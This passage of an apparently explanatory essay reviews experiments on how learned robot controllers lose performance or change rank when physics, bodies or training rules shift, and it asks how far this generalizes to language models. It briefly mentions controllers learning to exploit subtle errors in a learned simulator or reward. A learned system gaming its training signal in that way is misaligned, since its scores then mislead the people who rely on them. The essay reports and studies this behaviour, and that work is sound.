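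The ranking of controllers can also change when they move to a different simulator. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) trains controllers inside neural networks that have learned to imitate a simulator. The most accurate network produced the best controllers when they were tested inside the learned models, but not when they were tested in a detailed simulator. One possible explanation in the paper is that a very flexible model contains subtle errors that the controller learns to exploit. This resembles the overfitting explanation for evolved controllers.

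Some physical changes do not lower a controller's success rate. In *RL-100* (2025), a controller trained on a physical robot still pushed an object into place in every trial after the experimenters substantially changed the surface's friction. Another, trained to pour nuts, succeeded in 90% of trials with water. A robot that watches an object while pushing it can correct small errors as they occur, which may explain the first result. A success rate can also stay at 100% while the movement gets worse, because a slow, clumsy success counts as a full one.

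There is less evidence about gradient descent for robot swarms. In *Towards applied swarm robotics*, Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) argue that reinforcement learning appears to face the same reality gap as evolution. They base this partly on the scarcity of convincing experiments with real swarms. This is weaker evidence than a measured drop in performance, since researchers may avoid such experiments simply because of their cost.

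### Telling the controller about its body

A controller can handle different bodies more easily if it receives a description of the one it is controlling. Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues tested this in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026), using simulated drones with four or six rotors. The drones weighed between 20 grams and 2 kilograms, and their rotors could be tilted or placed asymmetrically.

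The description is based on how each rotor accelerates the drone. If f lists the thrusts of the rotors and m is the drone's mass, then in the drone's own frame

acceleration = B × (f/m) + the effects of gravity and rotation.

Each column of the matrix B gives the linear and angular acceleration that one rotor produces per unit of thrust divided by mass. The network also receives each motor's response time and its thrust coefficient, which relates thrust to rotor speed.

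Every controller was trained with PPO for five minutes on one graphics card. The test then measured how many of 1,024 random bodies could follow a looping path without crashing.

| Controller | Hexarotors | Quadrotors |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each body | 98% | 97% |
| Generalist with the description | 85% | 80% |
| Generalist without the description | 38% | 58% |

The description closed 78% of the gap between the uninformed generalist and the specialists for hexarotors, and 56% for quadrotors. The uninformed generalist had a memory, so it could in principle have inferred its body's properties from the first moments of flight. Konstantaropoulos and colleagues conclude that memory alone was not enough for such a wide range of bodies. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, since five minutes is very little time to learn to make that inference.

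The form of the description also mattered. Success on hexarotors fell from 85% to 67% when the network received mass and inertia as separate numbers instead of as part of B. It fell to 54% when the raw positions and orientations of the rotors replaced B. Leaving out the response times and thrust coefficients did not lower the success rate, perhaps because the network could infer them during flight.

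The informed generalist also flew three real hexarotors, with average position errors of 13 to 21 cm. But the simulated test bodies came from the same distribution as the training bodies, so the 85% does not measure performance on bodies outside that range. The researchers did not test the controller with a wrong description, which it would receive if a propeller chipped in flight. In *Dynamics Distillation*, telling a controller which surface it was on did not necessarily make it more robust, because the controller could come to rely on an inaccurate model of that surface.

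### Training rules that change which body looks best

A nominal setting includes more than physical parameters. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) kept the physics the same and changed the rule that ends a training episode when the robot falls. They used 100 simulated bodies from an earlier evolutionary experiment, which had selected 41 for speed on flat ground, 37 for walking on varied terrain and 22 for pushing a box across varied terrain.

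Each body got new controllers, trained with PPO under one of three rules for ending an episode. The episode ended when the torso dropped below 20% of its starting height, when it dropped below 50%, or only at the time limit (or if the torso rose too high). Three runs for each combination of body and rule gave 900 controllers, which were all tested on walking forward on flat ground.

The ranking of the bodies under the 50% rule correlated at only 0.21 with their ranking when falls did not end the episode. Random variation between runs alone would have given a correlation of about 0.89. The five best bodies under the 20% rule, if trained under the 50% rule, would have obtained only 49% of the reward of the five best bodies for the 50% rule.

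Part of this comes from rules that did not work as intended. In 11 bodies, the controllers usually fell below the 50% limit almost immediately, and in 28 short bodies, the torso could lie on the floor without dropping below the 20% limit. But with both groups excluded, the correlation between the two rankings was still about 0.25.

Bodies evolved on flat ground lost 45% of their reward when training continued after falls, compared with 16% for those evolved on varied terrain. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution on rough ground favoured bodies that can recover from awkward positions. The controllers were new, so any such advantage must lie in the body. The groups also differed in height and number of limbs, but these did not explain the whole difference in lost reward.

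All the final tests used the same physics, so parameter mismatch did not cause these losses. But the losses show that a robot's rank can depend on a training detail that many experimenters would not consider part of the task.

### Programs that have to be redesigned

In *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026), language models write programs that build and control machines in a two-dimensional simulator. Each task starts with a working program, which fails when the benchmark changes hidden parameters such as friction or material strength. The language model then has 20 attempts to repair the program and receives a report from the simulator after each one. The benchmark includes 144 such changes across 36 tasks.

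These scores measure adaptation, not how often a working program would keep working after a change, because the benchmark includes only changes that make the original program fail. The best method tested on the full benchmark used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and succeeded on 35.9% of the changes in at least one of two runs. GPT-5.5 reached 66.7% on the 24 changes involving static structures. Stronger models have appeared since, so current models may score higher.

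Some of the changed environments are also harder. When the models wrote a program from scratch, they succeeded in 32.3% of the original environments and in 6.4% to 13.4% of the changed ones. A repair may therefore fail because the new environment is difficult, as well as because the model relies on the old design. Both occur, since in many failed runs the models kept submitting programs that closely resembled earlier attempts.

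Zhan and colleagues also told some of the models which parameters had changed, and to what values. This helped the smallest model but had no clear effect on the best success rate, which was 14.6% with the information and 17.9% without it. On about 48 changes, that is a difference of one or two successes.

This differs from the result with drones, where information about the body helped a great deal. This is likely partly because the drone controllers had trained on many bodies and learned how to use the description. Every drone in a class also needs the same kind of response, a suitable thrust from each rotor. A bridge that collapses under its own weight may need a different structure, and knowing the strength of the beams is not enough to find one. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

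### The inference to learned systems in general

Two systems, whether language models or walking robots, can behave identically in every training situation and differently elsewhere, so a high training score never guarantees robustness. No experiment is needed to show this, but experiments are needed to find out how often and how badly systems fail after a change. Those in this field have measured this only for controllers of robots and simulated bodies.

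Within that domain, the measurements support the inference well. Large losses and rank inversions occur with both evolution and gradient descent. A test unlike the training setting can also be more informative, but not always. Ligot and Birattari's second simulator was better at ranking controllers from different families of methods, but it hardly helped to rank controllers within a family.

The controllers tested by Zhang and colleagues have billions of weights, yet they failed in most trials under the eleven changes. This weakens the objection that evolved controllers such as EvoStick's, which have 50 weights, are too small to represent general rules that a network with billions might learn. The largest controller did no better than the smaller ones, but the five also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. They learned mainly from demonstrations,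 so their failures cannot all come from exploiting errors in a reward.

A more serious objection is that friction, mass and delay are numbers, whereas a new dialect, a new group of users or a new incentive to cheat has no comparable scale. An experimenter can halve a physical parameter, test the values in between, and draw training conditions from the whole range. For the other changes, an experimenter cannot calculate a worst case over a stated range or an area under a curve, and domain randomization has no list of parameters to vary.

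Chen and colleagues tested a version of the robot controller π₀.₅ that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. The amount by which the images changed was therefore a poor guide to the loss in performance.

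In *RoboTwin-Phys*, π₀.₅ showed the opposite pattern: its performance fell a lot under physical changes and only a little under changes in appearance. The two results come from different tasks and different changes, so they do not contradict each other. But if robustness to changes in gravity does not predict robustness to blur in one robot, robustness to changes in friction is very weak evidence about how a language model will respond to unfamiliar users.

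Unlike floor friction, people can also react to the system. For example, someone who wants to get around a filter will look for inputs it handles badly. Training against an adversary imitates this to some extent, but the experimenter decides which forces or sensor errors the adversary may use. Experiments with fixed physical changes may therefore underestimate a system's losses when other people gain from its failures. This is an argument by analogy, and none of the robot experiments measures this effect.

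The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to other learned systems. The reasoning about selection generalizes better, because it requires only that a system be chosen by its score in one setting and used in another.

### When designers select on the test

A test in new conditions is useful because it played no part in the design. If designers run it on every version and keep the one with the best score, the test becomes part of selection. The final step of the recipe from Aljalbout and colleagues also makes the test part of the design, because the experimenter uses the real robot's results to adjust the simulator and then trains again. This is sensible if the controller will run only on that robot. But the robot's score is then no longer an independent estimate of how the controller would perform on other robots, or on the same robot after a year of wear.

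Part of the winner's score may then be luck, as with fitness recorded during evolution, and new trials under the same conditions would show this. The winner may also be suited to those particular conditions, which only trials under different conditions can show.

Qiu and colleagues ranked each body by its worst result under the three training rules. When the researchers used the same runs for selection and testing, the chosen bodies kept at least 91% of the reward of the best bodies for each rule. On runs not used for selection, they kept 83% to 85%, so luck accounts for some of the original score. The researchers then left out one rule entirely, and the results did not support using the method to predict performance under a rule it had not used.

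*PACE-Bench* made the changes harder until Qwen3-4B failed in two separate runs. A low score for that model is therefore partly a result of the test's design, and models with similar weaknesses may also be at a disadvantage.

Held-out tests can still be useful. A designer who uses a test once to choose between two controllers learns much less about it than one who checks it after every change to the training program. Designers can also divide the conditions into three sets: one for training, one for choosing between versions and one for a single final test. Pagliuca and Nolfi's procedure has only the first two.

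Using tests designed by other people also helps guard against researchers choosing tests that favor their own method. Zhang and colleagues fixed all the settings of their method before the final trials, then also tested it on five joint faults from another group's benchmark. On those faults, average success rose from 36.3% to 65.1%. This gain of 29 percentage points compares with 35 on the changes they had chosen, so most of the benefit did not depend on their choice of test.

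A new test for a robot may require only new values of friction, mass and delay. Designers of a system that deals with people could recruit new users and collect new tasks after the design is finished, but it would be harder to judge whether these differ enough from the old ones, because there is no agreed measure of the difference.
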